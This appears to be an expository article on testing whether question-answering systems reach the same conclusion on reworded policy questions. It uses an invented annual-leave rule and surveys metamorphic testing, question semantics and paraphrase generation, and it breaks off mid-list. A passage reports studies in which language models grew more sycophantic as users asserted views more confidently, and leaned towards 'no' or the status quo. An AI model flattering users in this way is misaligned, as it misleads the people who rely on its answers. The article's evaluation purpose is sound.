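# Paraphrase robustness of question answering: testing that equivalent questions yield the same material conclusion

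## What a paraphrase test of a question-answering system is

A paraphrase test checks whether a question-answering system reaches the same conclusion when the same question is worded differently. A tester rewrites a question several times without changing its meaning, gives every version to the system and compares the answers. If the system grants a request under one wording and refuses it under another, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell this without looking up the correct answer.

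Most systems now tested this way run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes its answers one token at a time. Its predictions are probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of 93 studies, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, that this can happen even when the operator makes the model pick the most likely token every time, because of the hardware and software it runs on.

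A particular employer's handbook is unlikely to be in the model's training text, and it may have changed since training. Many systems therefore add retrieval. A search step first selects handbook passages that look relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those passages in its input.

Policy question answering means answering questions about what a written set of rules permits, requires or grants in a given situation. The rules may be a staff handbook, an insurance contract, a statute or a privacy notice. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, split the task into a policy, a question and the facts of a case, from which the system has to produce an amount, a decision, a conditional answer or a request for more information. Conditional answers are common because people seldom mention everything a rule depends on. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov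 (2021), in *ConditionalQA*, collected over 3,000 questions about British public policies. In one, a widow who needs help with her husband's funeral asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. The answer is yes if she is arranging the funeral in the UK, but it may be no if another close relative of her husband is in work, and her question doesn't say whether either is true. Rules with several conditions are also common. In a hand-sorted sample of 100 questions and rules, *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (2018) found that about 41% had alternatives (this or that) and about 27% had joint requirements (this and that).

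### The five steps, on a two-sentence leave policy

An invented policy is enough to show the whole procedure:

> Unused annual leave lapses on 31 December. An employee who has completed 12 months of service may carry over up to five days if the line manager approves in writing before that date.

An employee asks:

> I have been an employee for two years and have four unused days of annual leave. Can I carry them over to next year?

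The stated facts (what the question tells the system about the asker's situation) meet two of the policy's requirements, because two years is more than 12 months and four days is fewer than five. The employee has not mentioned the line manager, so the correct conclusion is "yes, if the line manager approves in writing before 31 December". An employee who acted on a bare "yes" would not ask for approval and would lose the four days. The answer therefore has to get the material conclusion right, which is the part that would change what a reasonable asker does: the verdict, its conditions, amounts, deadlines and required steps.

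The test then runs as follows.

1. Take a seed question, the original from which the tester makes all the rewordings. Here it is the employee's question about the four days.
2. Write paraphrases, rewordings meant to ask exactly what the seed question asks. For instance: "Four days of my annual leave are still unused, and I have been an employee for two years. Can I move those days into next year?"
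3. Check them. Someone, or a second program, confirms that each paraphrase still asks the same thing on the same facts, and throws out any that does not. The example is valid. It keeps the two years, the four days and the word "employee", and it too leaves the manager out. A version that added "my manager has already signed it off" would fail the check.
4. Collect answers. The system receives the seed question and each valid paraphrase separately, with the same policy text behind it, so that the wording is the only thing the tester has varied. The seed question and its paraphrases together make up a paraphrase set.
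5. Compare conclusions. The tester looks past style and length and asks whether the material conclusion is the same in every answer.

Say the system answers the seed question with "Yes. You can carry over all four days, provided that your line manager approves in writing before 31 December." Here are two answers it might give to the paraphrase:

> As long as you get written approval from your line manager before 31 December, your four days will move into next year.

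> Yes. You can carry over all four days, because you have more than 12 months of service and are within the five-day limit.

The answer that begins "As long as" shares little wording with the original reply, but an employee who followed it would do exactly the same things, so the system passes. The answer that begins "Yes" uses the original reply's opening words and gives sound reasons, but it leaves out the manager, which changes the conclusion. A tester who only checked for the word "yes" would miss that change.

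Real tests vary in how much work each step takes. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-validated paraphrases, and allowed only the answers Yes, No and Neither, which made comparing conclusions trivial. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let 13 models answer freely. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and a filter discarded any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. A language model judge and a separate program that checked whether each question followed from the other then removed paraphrases whose meaning had changed.

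### Testing without an answer key

The tester doesn't need to know that the correct conclusion is "yes, if the line manager approves", because the test compares the system's answers with each other. This is useful because answer keys for policy questions take a lot of expert time and contain mistakes. Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks of policy decisions. In one, on income tax, the program that generated the key did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a certain subtraction gave a negative result. For one taxpayer, the key showed a refund of $387 when the rules gave a bill of $703, so a system that followed the rules was marked wrong. Applying the instruction changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai selected many of their findings case by case and do not estimate how common such errors are overall. They also found scoring programs that misread good answers, including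 one that deleted the decimal point from $259,487.13 before comparing amounts. A paraphrase test avoids errors in the key because it doesn't use one, but the person or program that reads the answers in step 5 can still misread them.

Software testers faced the same difficulty long before language models. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, consider a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is impractical to confirm that the returned route is the shortest. But the tester can run the program again from the destination back to the start. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug.

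The tester in this example compares the distances and ignores the routes, because two different routes may be equally short. Two differently worded answers may likewise have the same conclusion, so a paraphrase test compares conclusions rather than wording. The method fails on a network with one-way streets, where the journey back may really be longer. Similarly, if a rewording changes what a question asks, a different answer doesn't show that the system is inconsistent.

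Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a rule of this kind, a metamorphic relation, as an implication. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a system $f$ it is

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

where $\mathcal{R}_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $\mathcal{R}_o$ the relation that should then hold between the outputs. In their paraphrase relation, if $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$, then $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. Strict equality suits a system that outputs one of a few labels. For policy answers it is far too strict, and the output relation becomes $c(f(x_1)) = c(f(x_2))$, with $c$ standing for the material conclusion of an answer.

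If the conclusions seem to differ, the system may have contradicted itself, or the result may be a false alarm because $x_2$ was not a true paraphrase or the tester misread one of the conclusions. Cho and colleagues manually reviewed more than 900 reported failures, from 36 relations of many kinds, and judged only about 62% of them genuine. This is why the test includes a separate check in step 3, which is not a phase in the usual four-phase outline of metamorphic testing (choose inputs, transform them, run the system, check the relation).

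Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, tested reworded questions on systems that answer by copying a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. One paragraph described how growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe had flattened. Asked what "was happening to" subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe, the system answered "flattened". Asked what "was going on with" them, it answered "growth". Gan and Ng built a set of 1,062 paraphrases approved by human annotators and wrote another 56 by hand to steer systems towards a wrong phrase in the paragraph. All three systems they tested did worse on both sets than on the original questions. Because they scored every answer against a key, they measured the loss of accuracy rather than how often a system's answers to equivalent questions disagreed.

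A year later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the version without a key part of CheckList, a general method for testing language software, which borrows openly from metamorphic testing. In CheckList's invariance tests, the tester alters an input in a way that should make no difference and expects the same output. For example, swapping place names in a tweet about an airline should not affect whether a program rates it as positive or negative. A paraphrase test is an invariance test in which the alteration is a rewording. CheckList also has directional expectation tests, where the alteration should change the output in a known way. Their closest counterpart in policy work is the contrast question, which differs from the seed in one material fact. For example, if the employee has six months of service instead of two years, the correct conclusion becomes no.

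### Consistency and correctness

Suppose a system uses only the first sentence of the leave policy and answers every wording of the question with "No. Unused leave lapses on 31 December." It gets a perfect score on the paraphrase test, but its answer is wrong for every employee with two years of service and four days left. Because the test has no answer key, it can expose an error that comes and goes with the wording, but it can't distinguish an error the system repeats every time from a reliably correct answer.

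In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) define consistency without requiring answers to be true, and they measure accuracy separately. They gave language models statements with a blank to fill, such as the channel on which a television series "premiered" or "originally aired", and counted how often two wordings got the same answer. For comparison, they included a baseline that ignores the subject and always fills in the most common answer for that type of fact. The baseline was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, the most consistent real model, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate, so a ranking by consistency alone would have put the baseline first.

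Cho and colleagues tested on data with an answer key, so they could measure how many wrong answers the paraphrase test missed. Of roughly 23,000 test cases made by paraphrasing, pooled over three language models and four tasks, 24% passed although the answer to the original wording was wrong, and 7% failed and had a wrong original answer. The paraphrase test therefore flagged a little under a quarter of the cases in which the original answer was wrong. Another 10% of all cases failed although the original answer was right, and an ordinary test with a key, run only on the original wording, would have passed all of these. The figures are rough because the models are a few generations old, an automatic similarity score compared the free-text answers, and some of the failures were surely false alarms of the kind already described.

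Contrast questions catch some of the errors that paraphrases miss. A system that always answers no would give the same verdict to an employee with two years of service and one with six months, who should get different verdicts. But to write these questions, somebody has to read the policy closely enough to know that the answer changes at 12 months, which is a small part of an answer key.

With a full answer key, a tester can require both correctness and consistency. Elazar and colleagues also report a stricter score that credits a fact only when the model gets it right under every wording, and BERT-large drops from 48.1% to 29.5% on it. Faghih and colleagues use a similar all-or-nothing measure. On factual questions, they grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then look for changes of grade within a paraphrase set. Under that grading, two different wrong answers count as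 agreement. This may not matter much for a trivia question, but under the leave policy, one employee might be told "no" and give up on the four days, while a colleague is told "yes" without conditions, never writes to the manager and loses the days in January. Both answers are incorrect and would receive the same grade, but comparing their material conclusions shows the difference without an answer key.

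## When two policy questions ask the same thing

A tester needs a definition of "the same question" to check paraphrases in step 3 of the test. The definition can't be based on shared wording, because one added word can change a question's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

### A question as a set of possible answers

Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics and logic that describes meaning mathematically, defines the meaning of a statement as the set of situations in which it is true. Questions are neither true nor false, so Groenendijk and Stokhof's *Questions* explains their meaning through their answers. It starts from three principles that Charles Hamblin published in 1958: an answer is a statement; the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility; and knowing what a question means is knowing what counts as an answer to it.

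On this view a question divides up the possible situations. "Has the employee completed 12 months of service?" divides them into two groups, and "How many days of leave does the employee have left?" makes one group for each number. Such a division is a partition and each group is a block. For a yes/no question about a statement $p$, written $?p$, the block that contains a situation $w$ is

$$[?p]_w = \{\, w' : p \text{ has the same truth value in } w' \text{ as in } w \,\}$$

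A complete answer is a statement that narrows the possibilities down to a single block. Two questions are equivalent when they make the same partition. In practice this means that every complete answer to either question is also a complete answer to the other. (Groenendijk and Stokhof add that shared answers are not always enough. If a language has no words for the answers to two questions, the questions trivially share all the answers that anyone can express.)

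Two questions ask the same thing only if every complete answer to either one also completely answers the other. "Three" completely answers both "How many of my four days can I carry over?" and "Can I carry over any of my four days?", but "yes, some of them" completely answers only the second. Groenendijk and Stokhof call this one-way relation entailment. Because it can hold in only one direction, automatic paraphrase checks usually test whether each question entails the other.

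The definition also covers hypothetical situations, so two questions are not paraphrases just because they have the same correct answer today. Suppose one employee asks about four unused days after two years of service, and another asks about two unused days after three years. Under the leave policy, both should be told "yes, if the line manager approves in writing before 31 December". Their questions still differ, because if the employer raised the service requirement to 30 months, only the second employee would qualify.

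If the only possible answers to the seed question were "you can carry the days over" and "you cannot", the conditional answer "yes, if your line manager approves" would be incomplete, even though it is the best answer the policy supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a related difficulty with "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", where it is unclear what the full true answer should be. For policy questions, a simple solution is to read the seed as asking what the policy grants to anyone who fits the stated facts. The possible answers are then "yes, unconditionally", "yes, if the line manager approves in writing before 31 December", "yes, on some other condition" and "no". These are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and the correct one is complete.

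Semanticists disagree about how complete an answer must be. In Hamblin's and Lauri Karttunen's accounts from the 1970s, "Paul is coming" answers "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" even if Nina is coming too. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's partition account, only the full guest list counts as an answer. The stricter reading suits policies better, because an employee who asks what it takes to carry over leave and hears only about the 12 months of service can still lose the days by missing another requirement.

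Some questions do not fit the partition account. Groenendijk and Stokhof's example is "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", where naming any one shop is a satisfactory reply. "How can I avoid losing my four days?" works the same way, since the employee can either take the days before 31 December or get written approval. A system that gives one of these replies to the seed and the other to a paraphrase has not contradicted itself. A tester can avoid the problem by asking for all the ways or by leaving such questions out.

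### What policy questions need in addition

Because the correct conclusion also depends on the asker's situation, equivalent policy questions need the same stated facts.

Two equivalent questions must also have the same presuppositions. In Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have no true answer unless that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. If it didn't, the right reply is a corrective answer, which denies the presupposition instead of choosing yes or no.

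Write $F$ for the stated facts of a question, $S$ for its presuppositions and $\Pi$ for its partition. Then two policy questions $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equivalent under this condition:

$$q_1 \equiv q_2 \iff F_1 = F_2,\quad S_1 = S_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pi_1 = \Pi_2$$

The equality of facts concerns their content, so "two years" and "24 months" count as the same fact.

How closely a paraphrase must match the original question is open to argument. "I have been an employee for over a year" is less precise than "for two years", but both meet the leave policy's 12-month requirement, so the correct conclusion is the same. A tester could accept every rewording that doesn't change the correct conclusion under the current policy, which would keep some harmless paraphrases in the test. But the tester would have to work out the correct conclusion for each rewording, which amounts to writing an answer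 key. The paraphrase set would also go out of date if the employer changed the requirement from 12 months to 18.

Demanding identical facts avoids both problems, but taken to the extreme, it would rule out every rewording, since some imaginable rulebook could distinguish "move into next year" from "carry over". A workable standard lies in between. The tester imagines two people, each of whom can truthfully use only one of the wordings, and rejects the rewording if any rule an employer might plausibly write would treat them differently.

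Testers must decide whether two questions are equivalent without using the tested system's answers. If they counted two wordings as equivalent whenever the system gave the same conclusion for both, the test could never fail, because any wording that changed the conclusion would count as a different question. All questions about annual leave would also count as equivalent if the system always answered no.

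A milder version of this mistake is easier to make. A tester runs the test first, then checks only the paraphrases that produced disagreements. Removing the invalid ones is right, but invalid paraphrases that produced no disagreement stay in the set and count as passes, so the system looks more consistent than it is. It is safer to decide which paraphrases are valid before anyone sees an answer.

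### How rewordings go wrong

The easiest mistake in paraphrasing a question is to add a fact. "My manager has agreed. Can I carry my four days over?" adds an agreement that the seed does not mention, without saying whether it is in writing, so the correct conclusion becomes "yes, provided that your manager's agreement is in writing before 31 December". It is just as easy to add a reason for asking, because reasons make a question sound natural. If the employee wants the days "for when the baby arrives", the question now involves parental leave, for which many employers have separate rules.

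A rewording can also lose a fact. "I have worked here for two years and have four unused days of annual leave" sounds like the seed, but a contractor could say it too, and the policy covers only employees. The correct answer now depends on whether the asker is an employee. This error in the rewording is hard to spot from the results, because a system that assumes the asker is an employee gives the same conclusion as before and passes, while the tester marks a system that mentions the missing fact as inconsistent.

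Modal verbs and phrases such as "can", "may", "must" and "entitled to" express whether something is possible, permitted, required or owed. In the leave policy, "may carry over" means that the employee can carry days over if the manager approves. The answer to the seed question, "Can I carry them over?", is therefore yes, on that condition. "Am I entitled to carry them over?" means "Do I have a right to the days that the manager can't refuse?", and the answer is no, at least until the manager has approved. A system that answers yes to the "can" question and no to the "entitled" question has interpreted the policy correctly.

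Other modal verbs change the question further. The answer to "Do I have to carry them over?" is no, because the employee can take the days this year instead. "Should I carry them over?" asks for advice. Groenendijk and Stokhof note that a small change in a verb can call for a different kind of reply. "What are we having for dinner tonight?" asks for information, while "What shall we have for dinner tonight?" invites suggestions. Similarly, "Can you carry my four days over?" may be a request to book the carry-over, and a system connected to the employer's leave records might try to do it.

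Changes of scope and number are harder to notice. "Can I carry over my unused leave?" omits the four days, so a complete answer has to mention the five-day limit, which didn't affect the answer to the seed question. "Can I carry over four days every year?" is about a standing arrangement rather than one year's leave. The word "or" can also make a question ambiguous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can be a yes/no question or a request to pick a country. "Can I carry the days over or have them paid out?" has the same two readings, and it also introduces payment, which the policy doesn't mention.

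Reversing the polarity of a yes/no question need not change its meaning. In logic, $?p$ and $?\text{not-}p$ divide the possibilities in the same way. "Does the policy let me carry these days over?" and "Does the policy stop me from carrying these days over?" have the same complete answers, but "yes" to one corresponds to "no" to the other. A tester who compares only the first word of each reply will report a contradiction when the replies are consistent and miss one when the system answers "yes" to both.

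Negative questions in English are riskier rewordings. Groenendijk and Stokhof compare "Is John at home?" with "Is John not at home?" and observe that "no" means he is out in both cases, although in logic a "no" to the second would mean he is home. The negative form also expresses a worry that the answer will be no. So "Can't I carry them over?" asks the same question as the seed, with a hint of disappointment. Because a bare "yes" is easy to misread, a negative rewording needs an answer in full sentences.

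A reversal fails outright when the new question is not the exact opposite of the old one. "Will I lose my four days?" is not the exact opposite of the seed question, because its full answer includes the option of taking the days before 31 December, which doesn't involve carrying them over.

Small words often add new presuppositions to a question. "When will my four days show up in next year's balance?" assumes that the days will carry over, and the right reply corrects this by saying that they won't unless the manager approves in writing before 31 December. "Can I carry over my four days again?" presupposes that the employee has done it before. The leave policy doesn't limit repeated carry-over, but an employer could easily add a limit, so "again" fails the two-person standard.

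A rewording can change the date or place a question assumes without anyone noticing, especially when a tester writes it months after the seed. "Can I carry over the four days I had left last year?" implies that the employee is asking in January, when it is too late to request approval, so the answer is yes only if the manager has already approved it in writing. If the rewording moves the employee to another country, statutory leave rights there may override the handbook. Either change makes the rewording invalid as a paraphrase, but it produces a useful contrast question when a tester makes one such change deliberately and works out how the conclusion should differ.

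### Why ordinary synonyms fail in rule texts

A handbook may distinguish between terms that are interchangeable in most conversation, such as "annual leave", "holiday" and "time off". "Time off" can include sick leave, unpaid leave or hours off in return for overtime, and the carry-over rule covers none of these. If a question replaces "line manager" with "boss", it can also refer to a head of department whose approval would not satisfy the rule. "Worked for 12 months" may differ from "completed 12 months of service" if the handbook excludes career breaks from service.

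Synonyms in ordinary English cover the same typical cases but differ on borderline ones. Rules have to settle those borderline cases, and people tend to ask about a rule when their own case is one of them. Drafters also try to use one term for each thing throughout a document, so that readers can take a change of term as a change of meaning. In British employment law, for example, "worker" is a wider category than "employee", and many workers have the right to paid holiday but lack rights that only employees have. A tester who swapped the two words because a thesaurus lists them as synonyms could therefore change the correct answer.

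A filter that rejects rewordings too close to the original, like the one Faghih and colleagues used, makes this more likely. It is sensible for trivia questions, but in a short policy question a writer may well have to change the defined terms to get past it.

Employees write "boss" and "holiday", so if a test bans synonyms altogether and uses only the handbook's vocabulary, the employer learns little about how the system handles employees' questions. One solution is to accept a synonym when it can only mean one thing in context. If the question has already mentioned "four days of annual leave", calling them "those holidays" doesn't change the meaning. Another solution is to write the seed in everyday language, so that anything vague in it is equally vague in every paraphrase.

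### Paraphrase and framing

Framing experiments vary how a matter is presented, such as which option is the default or how sure the asker sounds, and measure whether people or programs respond differently. Reports often describe the two versions as the same question, which is true only when the new framing adds no fact that should affect the conclusion.

In a classic 1941 study of survey wording, Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question that pollsters had put to similar samples of Americans. Of those asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said no, but of those asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found more people unwilling to allow such speeches than willing to forbid them.

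Changing the verb adds no facts. If forbidding a speech just means not allowing it, the two questions divide opinions the same way and the gap comes entirely from wording. But somebody who would rather the government took no position could sincerely answer no to both. A policy can produce the same double "no". The leave policy doesn't mention selling unused days back to the employer, so "Does the policy allow me to sell them?" and "Does the policy forbid me to sell them?" both get a no. "Allow" and "forbid" are exact opposites only where the rules settle what happens in cases they don't mention, so a tester should swap them only when the policy addresses the matter directly.

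PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a related bias in language models. In experiments with moral dilemmas, the models systematically leaned towards answering "no", even when the researchers reworded a dilemma into a logically equivalent one. Human participants did not show this bias. The models' answers were inconsistent because the reworded dilemma had the same facts and the same possible answers.

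A 2026 study of climate advice is harder to classify. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy trade-offs, each in two versions. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers built 24 scenarios and tested each as a new plan and as an existing one, with trade-offs from 1% to 100%, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot.

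On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new, or about twice as often for existing plans. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes the effect as "7.5 times more likely", but 7.5 is a ratio of odds (the number of recommendations for a plan divided by the number against it). The two averages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios.

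ScholarPeer comments that only one thing about the dilemma had changed, which was the side already in place. That is a factual difference, so the two versions are not paraphrases. The difference may be relevant to the answer, since repealing a policy can waste money that people have spent on complying with it, and an existing policy has at least been tried. But it is hard to see why such considerations should double the rate of approval across such varied dilemmas. Anthropocene Magazine reports that the researchers think a preference for the status quo can be beneficial in some contexts and do not want developers to remove it.

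The study may also fail to separate a preference for the status quo from a tendency to answer "no". In Anthropocene Magazine's example, one wording asks whether to "implement" a policy and the other whether to "repeal" it. "No" preserves the status quo both times, so a chatbot that merely tended to say "no" would produce the same pattern. The same doubt applies to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), which had language models vote on Swiss referenda. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, but a "no" in a referendum usually keeps things as they are, so a tendency to say "no" could also explain the result.

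Other experiments don't depend on the word "no". *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser in which people divided a budget between highways and car safety. The prompts presented each of four allocations in turn as the current budget, and all the models favoured whichever one was current. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) found a similar preference in a large representative sample of people. Those who read that a town layout designed for walking and cycling was planned rated it lower than those who read that the same layout was already in place. So the preference for existing arrangements is probably real, even if the size of the effect in the climate study is uncertain.

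When someone asks what a policy grants, it matters whether the policy is in force. "Can I carry over four days under the policy that HR wants to introduce?" is about a rule that is not yet in force, and the correct answer may be that the current rule doesn't allow this. A tester should keep the policy's status fixed across a paraphrase set, just like the number of days.

Turning a question into a stated opinion is different from paraphrasing it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 yes/no questions, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", and had a language model turn each into ten assertions. Some were plain statements, and others began with "I believe that", "I am convinced that" or the same phrases about "the user". Half of the ten denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since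 superseded, answered each version ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, on a scale from 0 to 15 that covered flattery, excessive agreement and similar traits.

Answers to the questions scored close to zero. Answers to the assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose with the confidence of the assertion, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. The assertions do add the asker's own view, but that view should make no difference under a policy. An employee who writes "I am convinced that I can carry over my four days" needs written approval as much as one who asks whether they can.

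However, the experiment does not show that verdicts changed. Dubois and colleagues chose debatable questions without a single correct answer and graded how agreeable the replies were. A reply could congratulate the employee on knowing the handbook and still give the condition about the manager, leaving its material conclusion the same. To find out whether confidence changes conclusions about policies, a tester would have to run opinionated versions of policy questions and compare the conclusions. It makes sense to report those results separately from the paraphrase results, because the opinionated versions have the same correct conclusion but are not strict paraphrases.

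It also matters whether the employee is stating an opinion about the rule or a fact about the case. "I believe that unused leave carries over" is an opinion about the rule, and the system should check it against the policy. "I believe that my manager approved it last week" is a fact about the case that the employee is unsure of, and the answer should take it into account. Dubois and colleagues found that having a model first rewrite the assertion as a question reduced sycophancy sharply, and by more than telling it not to be sycophantic. They also warn that automatic rewriting may subtly alter what the user meant. Rewriting the employee's remark about the manager as "Does unused leave carry over?" would leave out the approval.

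## Writing the reworded questions

A seed question has far more valid paraphrases than anyone can test, and the way a tester picks a few of them limits what the result can show. Write $d(q) = 1$ if the system's material conclusion for paraphrase $q$ differs from its conclusion for the seed, and $d(q) = 0$ if it doesn't. The tester may want to know any of these:

$$\text{typical} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim U}[d(q)], \qquad \text{group} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim U_g}[d(q)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{q \in V} d(q)$$

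$U$ is the mix of wordings that real users produce, $U_g$ is the mix produced by one group of users, such as people writing in a second language, and $V$ is the set of all valid paraphrases. If one wording in fifty changes the conclusion and users choose all fifty equally often, the typical rate is 0.02 but the worst case is 1. An employer estimating how many employees will get a different answer needs the typical rate, while a developer looking for faults to fix can start from the worst case.

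### Questions in people's own words

Questions that employees have actually asked give the most direct evidence about typical behaviour. A tester can take them from a helpdesk log and group the equivalent ones. Policy questions rarely form large groups, though, because each asker has different facts. Of a hundred people asking about carry-over, one will mention three days, another nine, and another a manager who is off sick. The tester can get round this by keeping a message's phrasing and replacing its facts with the seed's. For example, "hi, got 9 days annual leave left, do they roll over??" becomes "hi, been an employee 2 years, got 4 days annual leave left, do they roll over to next year??"

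Privacy often rules out using logs. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Say It Another Way* for working from published studies of how people write.

The tester can also ask people to write paraphrases. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) compared people with an automatic method at finding rewordings that kept the meaning but changed a program's output. The study used two programs, one that answered multiple-choice questions about images and one that rated film reviews as positive or negative. For each program, the researchers took 100 items that it had got right and gave each item to three online workers, who had ten attempts and saw at once whether each attempt had changed the output. Other workers judged whether the rewordings kept the meaning.

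People succeeded 34% of the time on the image questions and 25% on the reviews, and the automatic method did about as well, at 36% and 26%. The best results, 45% and 33%, came from letting people choose among the automatic method's top five candidates. People also made larger changes. On the image questions, their rewordings differed from the original by 18 characters on average, compared with 6 for the automatic method.

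These workers were trying to break the programs, so their success rates are little evidence of typical behaviour. To estimate typical behaviour, the tester should not show the writers the system's answers, and preferably not the seed either, since people tend to echo a sentence they have just read. The tester can give them the facts as a form (status: employee; service: two years; annual leave left: four days; wants to use them next year) and ask them to write the question they would send.

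### Back-translation and replacement rules

The automatic method in that experiment was back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and then back into English. Ribeiro and colleagues used Portuguese and French. Back-translation takes little work and mostly produces natural sentences, but it often changes only a word or two. It also makes mistakes where words in the two languages don't match exactly in meaning. The French verb "reporter" can mean both "carry over" and "postpone", so "Can I carry them over to next year?" might come back as "Can I postpone them until next year?", which could be a question about moving a holiday the employee has already booked.

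Ribeiro and colleagues then turned individual rewordings into general replacement rules. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, summarise the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For each question that the system answers correctly, generate paraphrases until one changes the answer or the paraphrases drift too far from the original.
2. Extract the words that differ, and generalise them by part of speech. Changing "What health problem" to "Which health problem" gives the rule "What + noun → Which + noun".
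3. Discard rules that often change the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 90% of a rule's rewordings to be equivalent.
4. Select the rules that change the most answers, skipping those that mostly affect questions already covered.
5. Have a person review the remaining rules and keep the ones that reveal real faults.

In a system that answered questions about a paragraph, adding a second question mark made 3% of correct answers wrong. In the image program, changing "What" to "Which" before a noun made 3.9% of correct answers wrong, probably because none of the program's training questions began with "Which". A rule therefore gives a developer something specific to repair. When Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the image program on reworded examples, its error rate on questions altered by the rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. But a rule's error rate measures the effect of only one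 change of wording, and it is typical only for users who write that way.

A rule that is safe for one task can be wrong for another. For film reviews, human reviewers accepted a rule that replaced "is" with "was", because a positive review stays positive in the past tense. In a policy question, the same replacement can turn a question about this year's leave into one about last year's. Even with step 3, people still need to review the rules. Experts accepted, on average, fewer than nine of the 20 rules proposed for image questions.

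### Prompting a language model

A language model can now write fluent paraphrases on request, but without further instructions it may return much the same sentence every time. Faghih and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1-mini a different cue for each rewording. Their structural prompt describes the model as a careful, concise rewriter. It asks for different wording and structure on a single line, forbids any change of meaning, intent or sentiment, and adds one tip drawn at random from this list:

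- avoid repeating key nouns word for word where natural
- reorder the clauses or change the opening
- vary the sentence structure
- substitute safe synonyms
- slightly compress or expand the sentence
- add harmless connecting words
- switch between statement and question
- switch between active and passive

A second prompt instead specifies a tone (formal, casual, polite, confident, neutral, supportive or inquisitive) and forbids any change to the question's assumptions.

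Faghih and colleagues designed these cues for trivia and mathematics. Applied to the leave question, several of them could easily produce the errors described in the previous section:

| Cue | A rewording it might produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the clauses | "Can I carry over four unused days of annual leave to next year? I have been an employee for two years." | Valid |
| Safe synonyms | "I have been an employee for two years and have four unused days off. Can I carry them over to next year?" | "Days off" may include other kinds of leave |
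| Compress | "Four days left after two years here. Can I carry them over to next year?" | Loses "employee" and "annual leave" |
| Formal tone | "As an employee of two years' standing, am I entitled to carry four unused days of annual leave over to next year?" | Asks about a right |
| Confident tone | "I've been an employee for two years, so my four unused days of annual leave carry over to next year, right?" | Adds an opinion about the rule |

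For policy questions, the prompt should also list the facts and terms to keep, such as "employee", "two years" and "annual leave", and tell the model to add no others. Leaving the policy out of the prompt is safer, because a model that has read about the line manager's approval may mention it in the question.

Faghih and colleagues describe their paraphrases as a conservative lower bound on the variety of real wording, and expect real users to expose at least as much instability. This is plausible because real users make typing errors and leave questions incomplete. But average instability could still be lower across users' questions than across a model's paraphrases, for example if most employees use a few short, common phrases that the system handles well.

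### One type of change at a time

When a paraphrase changes the word order, the vocabulary and the tone together, a tester can't tell which of them changed the answer. AUGMENT, the method that Chataigner and colleagues developed, makes one type of change at a time. They tried five:

- prepositions ("results of the competition" becomes "results for the competition")
- synonyms ("bought" becomes "acquired")
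- active and passive voice
- formal style ("I got your email" becomes "I have received your email")
- African American English ("They are walking too fast" becomes "They walking too fast")

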